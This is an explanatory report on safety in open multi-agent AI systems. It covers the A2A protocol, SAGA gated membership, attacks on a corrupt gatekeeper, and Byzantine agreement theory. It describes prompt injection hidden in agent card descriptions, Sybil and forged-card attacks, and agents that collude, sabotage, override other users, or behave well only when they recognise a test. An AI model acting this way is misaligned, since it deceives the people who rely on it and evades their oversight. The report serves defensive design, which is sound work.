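# Keeping open systems of AI agents safe when some participants do not cooperate

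## Closed and open systems of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that plans and acts through software tools with little step-by-step supervision. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a system runs in a loop. The model plans the next step, the surrounding software turns that plan into an action such as a database query or an order, and the result becomes input for the next round. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. When two agents deal with each other, each is the other's counterparty, and they usually have different principals.

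Many designs for multi-agent systems assume that one organisation is in charge. It picks the agents, writes their instructions and can switch any of them off, so its engineers can reasonably assume that all the agents work towards the same goal. This assumption fails once agents acting for different people or organisations can find, message and pay one another. A seller's agent does not share the buyer's goal, and a stranger's agent may have been built to steal. Such a system needs safeguards that work even when some participants do not cooperate.

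Such encounters are still a small part of commerce. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, writing for the Australian government, consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026. They found that companies mainly used agents for internal work that staff can check, or for narrow customer-facing jobs under strict guardrails. They had not yet seen a company deliberately connect agents across its business functions. But consumers' personal agents, which don't need a compliance department's approval, had started to use services that companies had built for people.

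The running example is a firm that services industrial pumps and needs 400 shaft seals by the end of the month. It gives its purchasing agent a budget of $6,000 and tells it to get quotes, including from sellers the firm has never dealt with. The firm is the principal, and each seller's agent is a counterparty.

### One task through the Agent2Agent protocol

Agents can already make this exchange through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard that lets agents from different makers find each other, hand over tasks and return results. The A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* would call the pump firm's agent the client and each seller's agent a server.

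The exchange begins with an Agent Card, a machine-readable file in which the server's operator describes the agent. A client can look for the card at a fixed path on the seller's web domain, search a catalogue of agents, or use an address configured in advance. Every card must include a name, a description, a version number, at least one address for requests, the formats the agent handles and a list of skills. For example, a seller might list a skill called "quotes for industrial seals" and add a few sample requests. The field that names the organisation behind the agent is optional.

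For authentication, the card can list the kinds of credential that the server accepts, such as an API key, an OAuth token or a client certificate. The client has to obtain the credential outside the protocol, for example by opening an account with the seller, and then attach it to each request. The server must check each request against its declared requirements. The client should also check the server's TLS certificate, as a browser does with a website.

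The purchasing agent can now send a message asking for 400 nitrile rubber seals, 45 mm, to be delivered by the 30th. A message consists of parts, each holding text, a file, a link or structured data. The seller's agent may reply at once with its own message, or it may open a task, which has an identifier and a status. The status might go from "submitted" to "working", pause at "input required" because the seller needs to know the shaft speed, and end at "completed", "failed", "canceled" or "rejected". Meanwhile, the purchasing agent can check the status at intervals, hold a connection open, or register an address where the seller's agent sends updates. The result arrives as an artifact, in this case a quote with a price, a quantity and a delivery date.

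The buyer never sees how the seller's agent produced the quote. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), calls this opacity the design constraint behind the whole protocol. The client gets a card, a task identifier and a series of states, but never the other side's model, memory, tools or plan. Payment also happens outside the protocol, and Google Cloud and PayPal are developing a companion standard, the Agent Payments Protocol, for authorising it.

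The standard has become stable only recently. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Version 1.0, the first stable release, came out in March 2026, and version 1.0.1 followed in May. Vendors still build against the 1.0 series. MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) list 1.0.0 as the supported version for a connector released on 2 November. On 17 August 2026 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body within the Linux Foundation. According to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), the Agentic AI Foundation has more than 250 members, and its main backers include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. A technical steering committee runs the A2A project. Before the move, *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance* assigned each of the committee's eight seats to a different company, including Microsoft, Amazon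 Web Services, SAP and IBM Research.

It is harder to establish how widely agents use A2A. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports more than 150 supporting organisations and cites live deployments, including Huawei's phone assistant, which passes tasks to agents inside apps. Yet Dougherty's *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)* (2026), a developer's post that recommends the protocol, describes its usage as low and says the most advanced multi-agent work still runs on a single machine. Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026) found that five of 22 AI firms used it in November. These accounts are compatible, since an organisation can support a standard that few of its customers use. Who the parties are also matters, because an assistant and the apps on its own platform are hardly strangers.

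### What the protocol leaves open

If the purchasing agent has followed every recommendation in the specification, it has checked the TLS certificate and is therefore in contact with whoever controls the seller's domain. It also has the seller's own description of its services, but it still lacks most of what a careful buyer would want to know.

Signed cards help a little, though nobody has to use them. Under the A2A specification, servers may sign their cards, and clients should verify at least one signature before trusting a card. In internet standards, "may" means optional and "should" means strongly recommended but not required. AG2 is a framework for building agents, and its *Card Signing* documentation describes signing and verifying as options that developers turn on separately.

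The seller's software leaves out the card's signature field, rewrites the rest in a standard layout so that everyone computes over the same bytes, and signs the result with a private key. The client repeats the rewriting and checks the signature against the matching public key. The check fails if an attacker has since replaced the seller's address with another one. But the signature's header can specify where to fetch the public key, so a fraudster can write a card, sign it with a new key and publish that key, and the check will succeed. A successful check shows that the card hasn't changed since the key's owner signed it, which is useful only to a client that has some other reason to trust the owner. Ghumare (2026) likewise says in the second part of *A2A v1.0* that, after verifying the signature, the client must decide separately whether to give work to the organisation behind the key.

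The standard also leaves open whether the seller's agent is competent. A skill on a card is a name, a description, some tags and perhaps some examples. The standard does not define what the words mean or require anyone to test the claim. The seller's server also sets the status "completed", so a completed task may contain a useless quote. An intruder who takes over the seller's agent gains its domain and certificate, and often its signing key. The buyer cannot see the change because the protocol hides the agent's internal workings. A card can also carry an attack. According to Ghumare, the security firm Palo Alto Networks described cards with instructions to the client's model hidden in their descriptions. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an agent obeys text that it should treat as information.

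A2A also has no built-in way to admit, invite or remove members, according to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026), which compared five agent protocols against six functions that a self-governing community needs. An agent joins by publishing a card, so one seller can publish fifty cards on fifty domains and appear to be fifty competitors, which is a Sybil attack. Kang and Diponegoro add that developers could write membership rules as an extension to A2A, but found that nobody had.

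Information can be lost even between agents that trust each other. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, Rachel Neriya Schifter of the cloud data company Eon describes an internal assistant. Her team put three of the assistant's specialist agents behind A2A and found that the protocol did not carry the identity of the person who asked the question, or enough about an answer's origin for a second person to check it. The team would still choose A2A again.

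A2A defines how agents communicate and leaves it to others to work out which agents to trust, so it would be unfair to count all this as a failure of the standard. Web protocols don't establish whether an online shop is honest either; card networks, consumer law and review sites grew up around them to do some of that work. The pump firm could therefore see a valid agent card, a valid certificate and a completed task from a seller that will never ship anything.

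### Closed, federated and open systems

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common. They name the tiers singular governance, federated governance and open environments, called "closed", "federated" and "open" in this report.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Basis of trust | The pump firm's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | One organisation, for every agent | The organisation chose the agents itself | The purchasing agent asks the firm's own warehouse agent for seals |
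| Federated | Several organisations by agreement, or a party that mediates between them | The shared rules and whoever enforces them | The purchasing agent buys on a marketplace that vets its sellers |
| Open | No central authority; some parties may adopt common standards voluntarily | Verification, or none at all | The purchasing agent writes to any seller whose card it finds |

In a closed system, the operator can respond to a failure directly. If the warehouse agent keeps misreading requests, the firm can require a form with fixed fields, change the model or restore an earlier state. On a marketplace, the firm controls only its own agent and relies on the marketplace for other measures, such as suspending a seller. In an open system, there may be nobody to ask for such measures. Reid and colleagues stress that the risks accumulate from tier to tier, while the deploying organisation can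 apply fewer of the remedies itself. Some deterrents also weaken, because an agent's identity can be short-lived and nobody can dismiss or sue software. An injured party can still take the principal to court if it can find out who that is.

The technology does not determine whether a system is closed, federated or open, since A2A works the same way in all three. An organisation can enter an open system by deciding to deploy there, but it can also do so without noticing. A company that builds a chatbot for its customers may regard the system as closed because it governs every agent it installed. Once a customer uses a personal agent to talk to the chatbot, the system contains an agent the company does not govern, and Reid and colleagues warn that failures typical of federated or open settings can then follow.

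### Faulty, self-interested and hostile sellers

Participants can fail to cooperate in several ways that call for different remedies. For example, three sellers might each send the pump firm a bad quote.

The first seller's agent is faulty. It has read 45 mm as 54 mm, a mistake that benefits nobody and that the seller would gladly correct. Such faults are common even when all participants are on the same side. Reid and colleagues cite an empirical study in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from miscoordination between the agents. They also give an invented example in which a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on in plain prose, and the booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumptions about travelling executives. It books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. The booking was wrong even though both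 agents were honest in the distributed-computing sense, meaning that they followed the procedure as written.

Another seller has plenty of seals in stock, but its agent reports that only one batch is left, because buyers who believe this pay more. This agent is self-interested, meaning that it departs from the rules only when doing so benefits it or its principal. A fraudster who takes the money and ships nothing is also self-interested, and so is a purchasing agent that requests quotes it will never accept in order to learn its rivals' prices. In each case, changing the rewards would change the behaviour. If lying about stock lost the seller more than it gained, its agent would have no reason to lie.

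The remaining seller is a front for a competitor that wants the firm's pumps to stand idle. It offers the seals below cost, wins the order, stalls until the end of the month and pays whatever penalty the contract contains. A hostile agent aims to harm others even when doing so also harms itself, so a fine that would deter the fraudster is an expense this seller has budgeted for. A large enough penalty may still exhaust that budget, but the buyer would have to know its size and usually does not.

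The purchasing agent sees only three quotes. It cannot tell a seller's motive from its quote, and a seller's category may change, for instance when an intruder takes over an agent that had been honest for months. Researchers in distributed computing therefore often use a category that ignores motive. A Byzantine agent may behave in any way, whether through error, takeover or malice. A defence that works against Byzantine agents covers all three sellers, but designing for the worst case tends to require more resources than designing for a known motive.

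### Guarantees, safety and liveness

A guarantee is a property that holds whenever a stated list of assumptions holds. For example, a payment service might hold the pump firm's money and release it only when a courier confirms delivery. If the service follows that rule and the courier's confirmations are true, the firm never pays for seals that did not arrive. If the seller bribes the courier to confirm a false delivery, the firm loses its money even though the reasoning is valid, because the assumption about the courier is false. The guarantee also doesn't cover quality, so the firm could still pay for a box of the wrong seals.

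One can therefore challenge a guarantee by finding a mathematical error in its derivation or by showing that its assumptions do not describe the system in which someone wants to use it. With open systems, the assumptions are usually the more serious worry. For example, "fewer than a third of the participants are faulty" has a clear meaning when an organisation has a list of the participants, but is much less clear when anyone can add more at any time.

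Distributed computing divides guarantees into safety properties and liveness properties. A safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens, for example that the purchasing agent never commits more than $6,000. "Safety" has a narrower meaning here than in "AI safety". A violation happens at a definite moment, and a log can record the order that broke the limit. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the purchasing agent obtaining a usable quote. No finite wait can prove that this property has failed, because the quote could still arrive later. A firm with idle pumps can't wait indefinitely, however, and adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, where the bad event is having no usable quote by the 30th.

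It is easy to guarantee either safety or liveness alone. An agent that refuses to deal with strangers will never overpay one, but it can't buy anything from them. An agent that accepts the first quote it receives will finish quickly but may pay for something worthless. Getting both is hard when some sellers are trying to prevent it. A2A gives little help with liveness. A seller's server can leave a task at "working" indefinitely, and the client's request to cancel may fail, so the buying agent needs its own time limit and another seller to turn to.

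### Five views of where safety can come from

One approach to safety relies on a body that decides who may join the system and can expel those who misbehave. Researchers on fault-tolerant agreement accept that some members will be faulty or malicious, and design procedures that let the group still reach a sound decision as long as there are not too many of them. Economists who study mechanisms (rules that turn participants' reports or bids into outcomes and payments) want to make honest reporting each participant's most profitable choice. Others would design markets on the assumption that they will be attacked, and use deposits, reputations and similar devices to make attacks expensive or unrewarding. A fifth approach is to restrict what one's own agent can read, spend and disclose, whoever it deals with, without trying to govern other people's agents.

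## The case for restricting who may join

The operator of a closed system can inspect and test every agent before it starts work, and correct or remove it afterwards. The pump firm's purchasing agent and warehouse agent can deal with each other without deposits, contracts or reputation scores. If the warehouse agent reports 60 seals on the shelf, the figure may be wrong, but nobody gains from the error. Supporters of restricted membership argue that such cooperation is valuable and hard to rebuild once strangers have joined, so an organisation should give it up only when it has to.

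### Cooperation under one operator

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic set 1,000 agents to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995, states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The agents finished in 28.7 hours. In September, a researcher and a few dozen agents had taken 11 days to do the same task, and the larger team used a third as many output tokens (the units of text that a model produces). The comparison somewhat favors the larger team, because that team ran on a newer model and started with 47 lemmas from the September proof.

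One lead agent split the problem into parts and assigned them to 999 helpers, which claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in a common database. This arrangement relied on every helper cooperating. A hostile agent with the same access could have claimed tasks and abandoned them, or filled the notes with false leads.

Anthropic could also repair the system when it broke down, but only because it controlled every agent's working environment. In early attempts at the September proof, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively, so the company moved them all to a platform that recorded which statements still needed proof. Later, more than half of its 100-agent runs failed or needed a restart because the single machine they shared ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Anthropic then gave each agent its own virtual machine.

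Even so, Anthropic did not rely on goodwill alone. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions, and a grader checked each proof the agents submitted. For the September run, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Lean checked the finished proof and that another program confirmed it proved the right theorem. With these checks, a dishonest helper could waste the team's time but could hardly slip a false lemma into the result. The pump firm has no comparable way to check whether a seller will ship, so it would depend far more on the seller's honesty.

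*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly what happens when agents serve different people. It ran models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated settings where several users' everyday tasks drew on a shared resource. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Depending on the model and the setting, agents stalled as teams grew, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped when the agents shared a budget. Blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped with group orders. Somebody needs the authority to impose rules like these, and in a closed system the operator has it.

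### Faulty agents inside a closed team

Careful selection makes bad members less likely, but some will still get in or go wrong later. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how much damage such members do. They ran six multi-agent systems on four kinds of task. To simulate clumsy and malicious agents, they used two methods, AutoTransform and AutoInject, which introduce mistakes into an agent's responses.

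The systems had three kinds of structure. In a chain, agent A passes its work to B, and B passes its own to C. In a flat team, neighbours send messages to each other. In a hierarchy, A directs B and C, which also talk to each other. The hierarchy's performance fell the least, by 5.5%, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for the other two. A plausible explanation is that B and C can catch each other's mistakes while A keeps the task on course. If so, a faulty A would be a more serious problem.

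Huang and colleagues also tried two remedies. Challenger lets each agent dispute the others' outputs, and Inspector is an extra agent that reviews and corrects messages. With these remedies, the teams recovered up to 96.4% of the errors that faulty agents had made. But this figure is for inserted mistakes, and a saboteur that knew about the Inspector could choose errors that the Inspector was likely to miss.

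Agents from a single developer can misbehave even when no one inserts mistakes. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of its own Claude agents. According to the company, agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear hierarchy. An operator can avoid some of this trouble by assigning ranks and fixed formats, and can shut down two agents that collude. But it still has to look for collusion, because owning the agents does not guarantee that they cooperate.

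### Gated membership through SAGA

The pump firm cannot own its suppliers' agents, but it could require them all to pass through a gatekeeper. Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) built and tested such a system, called SAGA, at Northeastern University. Its gatekeeper is a central service called the Provider, which keeps one register of users and another of agents. Suppose the firm uses SAGA and invites sellers' agents to contact its purchasing agent with quotes.

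A seller opens an account with the Provider, and an outside identity service confirms that a real person is behind it. The seller then generates cryptographic keys for its agent and signs a record of the agent's identifier, device, network address and public keys. The Provider verifies the signatures, checks that no other agent has the same identifier or address, and adds its own signature. Anyone who later deals with the agent can trace it to its owner's account.

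The pump firm writes a contact policy for its purchasing agent. Each rule gives a pattern for agents' identifiers and a budget of one-time keys for any agent that matches it. In an example from Syros and colleagues, a policy allots 25 keys to any agent from a certain company, 10 to any of the company's calendar agents and 15 to Alice's calendar agent. Alice's calendar agent matches all three rules and gets 15 keys because the most specific rule applies. An agent that matches no rule gets none.

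To contact the purchasing agent, a seller's agent sends a request to the Provider. If the policy allows the contact, the Provider sends back the purchasing agent's address and a one-time key, and deducts one from the seller's budget. The two agents then use a Diffie-Hellman exchange to agree on a secret. One agent holds a secret number x and the other holds y, and they publish gˣ mod p and gʸ mod p, where p is a large prime. Each raises the other's public value to the power of its own secret, and both arrive at gˣʸ mod p, which an eavesdropper cannot feasibly compute. In SAGA, x belongs to the seller's agent and y to the one-time key, so the result is specific to that pair of agents.

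The purchasing agent uses this shared secret to encrypt an access token that contains an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. The seller's agent attaches the token to each message, and the purchasing agent checks it. The two agents exchange messages directly, and the seller's agent returns to the Provider only when it needs a new token. With a budget of ten keys and ten requests per token, the seller can send at most 100 requests before the firm has to renew the budget.

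The firm can revoke the seller's access by setting the seller's budget to −1, after which the Provider issues that seller no more keys. An owner can also deactivate its own agent at any time. SAGA adds little delay, only 0.165 seconds on tasks that took between 28 seconds and six minutes, when each token was good for ten requests.

SAGA guarantees that one agent can contact another only if a verified person has registered the sender and the recipient's owner permits the contact, and then only within the limits on keys and tokens. This holds if the Provider follows the protocol, the identity service can tell people from software, owners keep their credentials secret and the cryptography is sound. Syros and colleagues also assume that the network can absorb floods of traffic. The guarantee allows for a Provider that observes who contacts whom.

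The researchers tested eight attacks, and seven failed. The malicious agent tried to connect without a certificate, without a key or token, with an expired token, under another agent's identity, with a stolen token and against the recipient's policy. It also tried to register copies of itself, but that failure is less informative because the researchers assume that software cannot pass the identity check. In the eighth attack, the malicious agent had a valid token and got through until the token expired. The fraudster who takes the pump firm's money and ships nothing would also have a valid token.

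### Conduct after admission

An agent may behave differently after a gatekeeper has vetted it. The record that an agent's owner signs in SAGA lists names, addresses and keys, but not the agent's model or instructions, so a seller could replace both without registering again. An intruder who takes over a registered agent gains its permitted contacts and any tokens it holds, though short-lived tokens limit how long the damage can continue.

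A marketplace could go further than SAGA and test sellers' agents before admitting them, then repeat the tests at intervals. The tests would catch many faulty agents, such as the one that reads 45 mm as 54 mm. They would be less effective against a fraudster, whose agent can behave well whenever it recognises a test.

Expulsion is also weaker in SAGA than in a closed system. Users cannot deactivate one another's agents, which stops a firm from removing its rivals. But it also means that when the pump firm blocks a fraudulent seller, it protects only itself, and the next buyer has to discover the fraud itself. A marketplace operator with the power to suspend sellers could protect all its buyers, provided they trusted it to use that power fairly.

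The contact policy is least useful when the pump firm wants quotes from sellers it has never dealt with, which is also when the firm needs it most. If the firm writes a rule for each known supplier, new ones stay out. If it writes a rule that any sales agent can match, it depends entirely on what the Provider checked at registration. SAGA's Provider checks that a person owns the agent, but does not check whether that person has any seals to sell.

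Still, registration makes an agent's owner easier to find and sue, which gives a seller with a business to lose a reason to behave. The threat of a lawsuit is less of a deterrent to someone who has paid a stranger to register for him.

### A compromised Provider

All of SAGA's protections depend on the Provider, which makes it an attractive target. In *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026), two of SAGA's designers and a colleague carried out 16 attacks in which an attacker controlled part of the Provider.

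A corrupt Provider can skip the identity check and admit an agent with no accountable person behind it. It can also acknowledge an owner's request and then ignore it. The pump firm, for example, could believe it has blocked a fraudster who can still write to it. The Provider can also issue extra keys, refuse contacts that the policy allows, leak private data or lock users out. A lockout can be permanent, because SAGA allows each person only one account and a corrupted registration may occupy it.

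Running the Provider on several machines does not solve the problem by itself. Laws and colleagues started from a version that uses Raft, a common method for keeping copies of a database consistent. With 2f + 1 machines, Raft can keep working when up to f of them crash, but it is not designed to handle machines that send false information. They therefore proposed four stronger designs and measured the overhead of each.

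| Design | Method | Cost compared with ordinary SAGA |
|---|---|---|
| SAGA-BFT | Several machines must agree on every operation | About 1% of the throughput for the most common requests |
| SAGA-MON | The cloud operator compares the Provider's messages with changes in its database | About 95% of the throughput |
| SAGA-AUD | Users send test requests to which they know the right answers | About 85% of the throughput |
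| SAGA-HYB | SAGA-BFT handles the most sensitive agents and SAGA-MON the rest | As little as twice the latency |

SAGA-BFT gives the strongest protection. It needs 3f + 1 machines to withstand f corrupt ones, so withstanding one takes four machines, and the number of messages can grow with the square of the number of machines. The lost throughput would cripple a Provider with millions of agents, but a single buyer would notice it much less. Setting up contact took about 2.5 seconds instead of a third of a second, in tasks where the models' own processing took between 8 and 34 seconds.

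Monitoring adds much less overhead, but it detects attacks rather than preventing them. For example, when an owner asks to revoke an agent, the monitor checks that a matching change appears in the database almost at once. In the experiment, the monitor allowed 100 milliseconds and caught every attack the researchers injected. It needs a complete record of the Provider's traffic and an accurate copy of the database, so users have to trust the cloud operator that supplies them.

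Users can audit the Provider without special access. For example, an auditor might register two agents whose policies forbid contact and see whether the Provider connects them. If the Provider cheats on a fraction α of requests, and each check detects cheating, when it occurs, with probability q, then a cycle of m independent checks detects it with probability s = 1 − (1 − αq)ᵐ. If a cycle runs every δ seconds, the expected time to detection is δ/s. An auditor that makes four perfect checks every 15 seconds would take about 20 seconds on average to catch a Provider that cheats on 30% of requests, but about an hour to catch one that cheats on 0.1%.

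The formula assumes that the Provider treats auditors like everyone else, so the experiment spread its attacks across all users. A Provider bribed to betray only the pump firm would answer every other user's checks correctly. It would need to recognize only the firm, not the auditors. The firm could run checks from its own account, but the Provider might still cheat only on a single valuable order.

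None of the four designs stops a corrupt machine from leaking the private data it stores. SAGA-BFT also would not stop a company that owned all four machines from cheating. Different organisations would have to run the machines to prevent that.

### Market power and the right to exclude

An honest and secure gatekeeper may still turn agents away for commercial reasons. The owner of a large marketplace profits when customers browse pages that promote products, and another company's shopping agent may bypass those pages. Rules that exclude thieves can therefore also exclude competitors. American courts are now considering how far the law supports such exclusion.

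Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon relied partly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law that prohibits unauthorised access to computers. In a precedent useful to Amazon, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users have shared their passwords with that party, as Mondaq recounts. According to PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Narrows CFAA Reach in Perplexity Agentic Commerce Ruling*, a district court found "strong evidence" of unlawful access and granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

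On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that, in the court's view, the user who gives the agent a task accesses Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to succeed under the federal law or its Californian counterpart. The court also considered competition, and MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes its view that the ban "would impair consumer choice". MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September.

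The decision is narrow. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the court answered a new question on the facts presented. The case went back to the lower court for further proceedings. A ruling that an agent's maker has probably not broken a hacking law does not require a platform to let the agent in.

Amazon has continued to exclude agents by other means. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, on 20 September, after Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the service. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Both moves rely on contract law, and Muse users saw a notice that unauthorised agents violate the conditions Amazon's customers have accepted.

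Amazon cites both security and commercial concerns. It complains that Muse appears to capture customers' login details and that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. Whatever the courts decide, Amazon can exclude only the agents it recognises, and it says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing.

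## The case for agreement protocols that tolerate faulty members

A group that cannot keep out every bad member can still reach agreement by using a Byzantine fault-tolerant procedure, which works whatever the bad members do, as long as there are few enough of them. SAGA-BFT is one such procedure. It needs four machines to withstand one corrupt machine, a requirement that follows from a theorem published in 1980.

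### The agreement problem

Suppose the pump firm joins a brewery and a dairy to buy seals in bulk. The seller gives a discount only if all three order, so a firm that orders alone pays too much. The brewery's agent negotiates with the seller and then tells the other two agents to order or to wait.

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, described the same difficulty as a story about a commanding general who sends orders to his lieutenants when any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. A solution must meet two conditions:

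- All honest recipients act on the same instruction.
- If the sender is honest, every honest recipient acts on the instruction it sent.

If the brewery's agent is Byzantine, the others may either order or wait, as long as they do the same thing. A single message to each of them can't ensure this, because the brewery's agent can tell one to order and the other to wait. So the recipients have to compare what they were told, and a Byzantine recipient can lie about what it was told.

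The same procedure also works when every member contributes to a decision. If each firm has a quote from a different seller, the group runs the procedure once per firm. All honest members then hold the same list of quotes and can apply the same rule to it, such as choosing the lowest price.

### Three members and one traitor

Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) that three computers cannot tolerate a fault in one of them unless they can sign their messages. Lamport later wrote that people had generally assumed three were enough.

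Suppose the brewery tells the pump firm's agent to order, but the dairy's agent reports that the brewery told it to wait. One of the two is lying. If the dairy is lying, the brewery is honest, and the second condition requires the pump firm to order. If the brewery is lying, the first condition requires the pump firm to do whatever the dairy does. But the pump firm's agent sees the same messages in both cases, so it has to act the same way and order in both.

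If the brewery tells an honest dairy to wait and the pump firm reports being told to order, the dairy has to wait, by the same reasoning. So when the brewery is the liar, the pump firm orders while the dairy waits, and the first condition fails.

Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust informal arguments of this kind, which have often led to wrong results in this field. The rigorous proof by Pease and colleagues shows that even unlimited extra rounds of messages don't help, because the liar can keep its story consistent.

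The result extends to larger groups. If nine members could tolerate three traitors, then three members could each simulate three of the nine and so tolerate one traitor, which is impossible. In general, a group of n members can tolerate f Byzantine ones only if n ≥ 3f + 1. Lamport and colleagues show that rough agreement, such as getting the loyal lieutenants to attack within ten minutes of one another, requires just as many loyal generals as exact agreement.

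### Four members and overlapping quorums

If a paper mill joins the buying group, the group has four members and can tolerate one traitor. The brewery sends its instruction to the other three, and each of them tells the other two what it received. Each recipient then has three reports and follows the majority, or waits if there is no majority.

If the brewery is honest and the dairy lies, the pump firm has true reports from the brewery and the paper mill and an invented one from the dairy, so the majority is right. If the brewery lies, the other three are honest and relay its messages truthfully, so they all end up with the same three reports and make the same choice.

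This method needs many more messages as groups grow. Tolerating two traitors takes seven members and three rounds, and the last round alone can take 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 messages for a single instruction. Later protocols rely on voting and need far fewer messages.

One silent member could block a vote that requires everyone, so a group of four has to act once any three members, called a quorum, agree. Two quorums have 3 + 3 = 6 places between them, but there are only four members, so they share at least two. At most one of those two is Byzantine, which leaves at least one honest member in both quorums. An honest member never votes for two conflicting instructions on the same question, so "order" and "wait" cannot both win a quorum.

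With only three members, the group would have to act on two votes. Two pairs may share just one member, and if that member is the traitor, it can vote differently in each pair.

In a group of n = 3f + 1 members, of which at most f are faulty, a quorum is n − f = 2f + 1 members. Any two quorums share at least 2(2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1 members, one more than the maximum number of faulty members.

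*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a working system built on this principle. Several computers, called replicas, each run a copy of the same service. One of them, the primary, numbers each request and sends it to the others. Each replica accepts at most one request for each number and tells the rest which one it accepted. Once a quorum has reported accepting the same request to a replica, that replica announces that it is ready to proceed. It carries out the request when a quorum has made the same announcement. The user trusts a result once f + 1 replicas have returned it, because at least one of them must be honest.

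If the primary stalls or cheats, the other replicas replace it. The second vote ensures that each request keeps its number, so the new primary cannot reorder work already done. Castro and Liskov used the method to run a shared file system that was only 3% slower than the standard version without replicas.

### Signatures and network delays

With signatures, a dishonest recipient in the three-member problem can no longer invent an instruction from the brewery. If the brewery signs "order" for the pump firm and "wait" for the dairy, the two can exchange the signed messages. Both then have proof that the brewery cheated, so they default to waiting. The signed protocol by Lamport and colleagues works for any number of dishonest members, though agreement is only meaningful when at least two members are honest.

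This solution needs a known limit on how long messages take, so that the pump firm's agent can tell when no further evidence will arrive. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, studied less predictable networks, including ones where messages arrive within some maximum time that nobody knows in advance.

Messages between the pump firm and the dairy may be slow while the brewery's arrive at once. Neither firm can then tell whether the other is slow or has stopped for good. If each must eventually act without the other, the pump firm may order and the dairy may wait before either sees the other's signed message. Signatures would expose the brewery only after the two firms had made different decisions. The table gives the smallest group that can tolerate f faulty members, according to Dwork and colleagues.

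| Type of fault | Known maximum delay | Maximum exists but is unknown | No maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members stop without warning | Any size | 2f + 1 | Impossible |
| Byzantine members, signed messages | Any size | 3f + 1 | Impossible |
| Byzantine members, unsigned messages | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 | Impossible |

The last column follows from a theorem that Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985). In a fully asynchronous network, which has no limit on delays and no common clock, no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision if even one member may stop without warning. This holds even if no member lies and the network eventually delivers every message.

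In the proof, a group is undecided if it could still reach either outcome, depending on the order in which messages arrive. Fischer and colleagues first show that every protocol has an undecided starting point. If a protocol had none, changing the members' initial preferences one at a time would at some point flip the outcome, so a single member's preference would make the difference. But if that member stopped at the outset, the others could not know its preference and would have to decide the same way whatever it was.

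They then show that an undecided group can always receive its oldest waiting message, perhaps after some others, and remain undecided. An unlucky order of delivery can therefore keep the group undecided forever, even if every message arrives.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that the group will finish (liveness), but a protocol can still ensure that members never make conflicting decisions. Fischer and colleagues mention two ways around their result: assume something about timing, or accept a protocol that finishes with probability 1 instead of with certainty. Castro and Liskov make an assumption about timing, but only for liveness. Their replicas never carry out conflicting requests, however slow the network is, and make progress as long as delays do not grow indefinitely. An attacker who slowed the buying group's messages could make it miss its end-of-month deadline, but could not make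 its honest members act on conflicting instructions.

### Votes weighted by confidence

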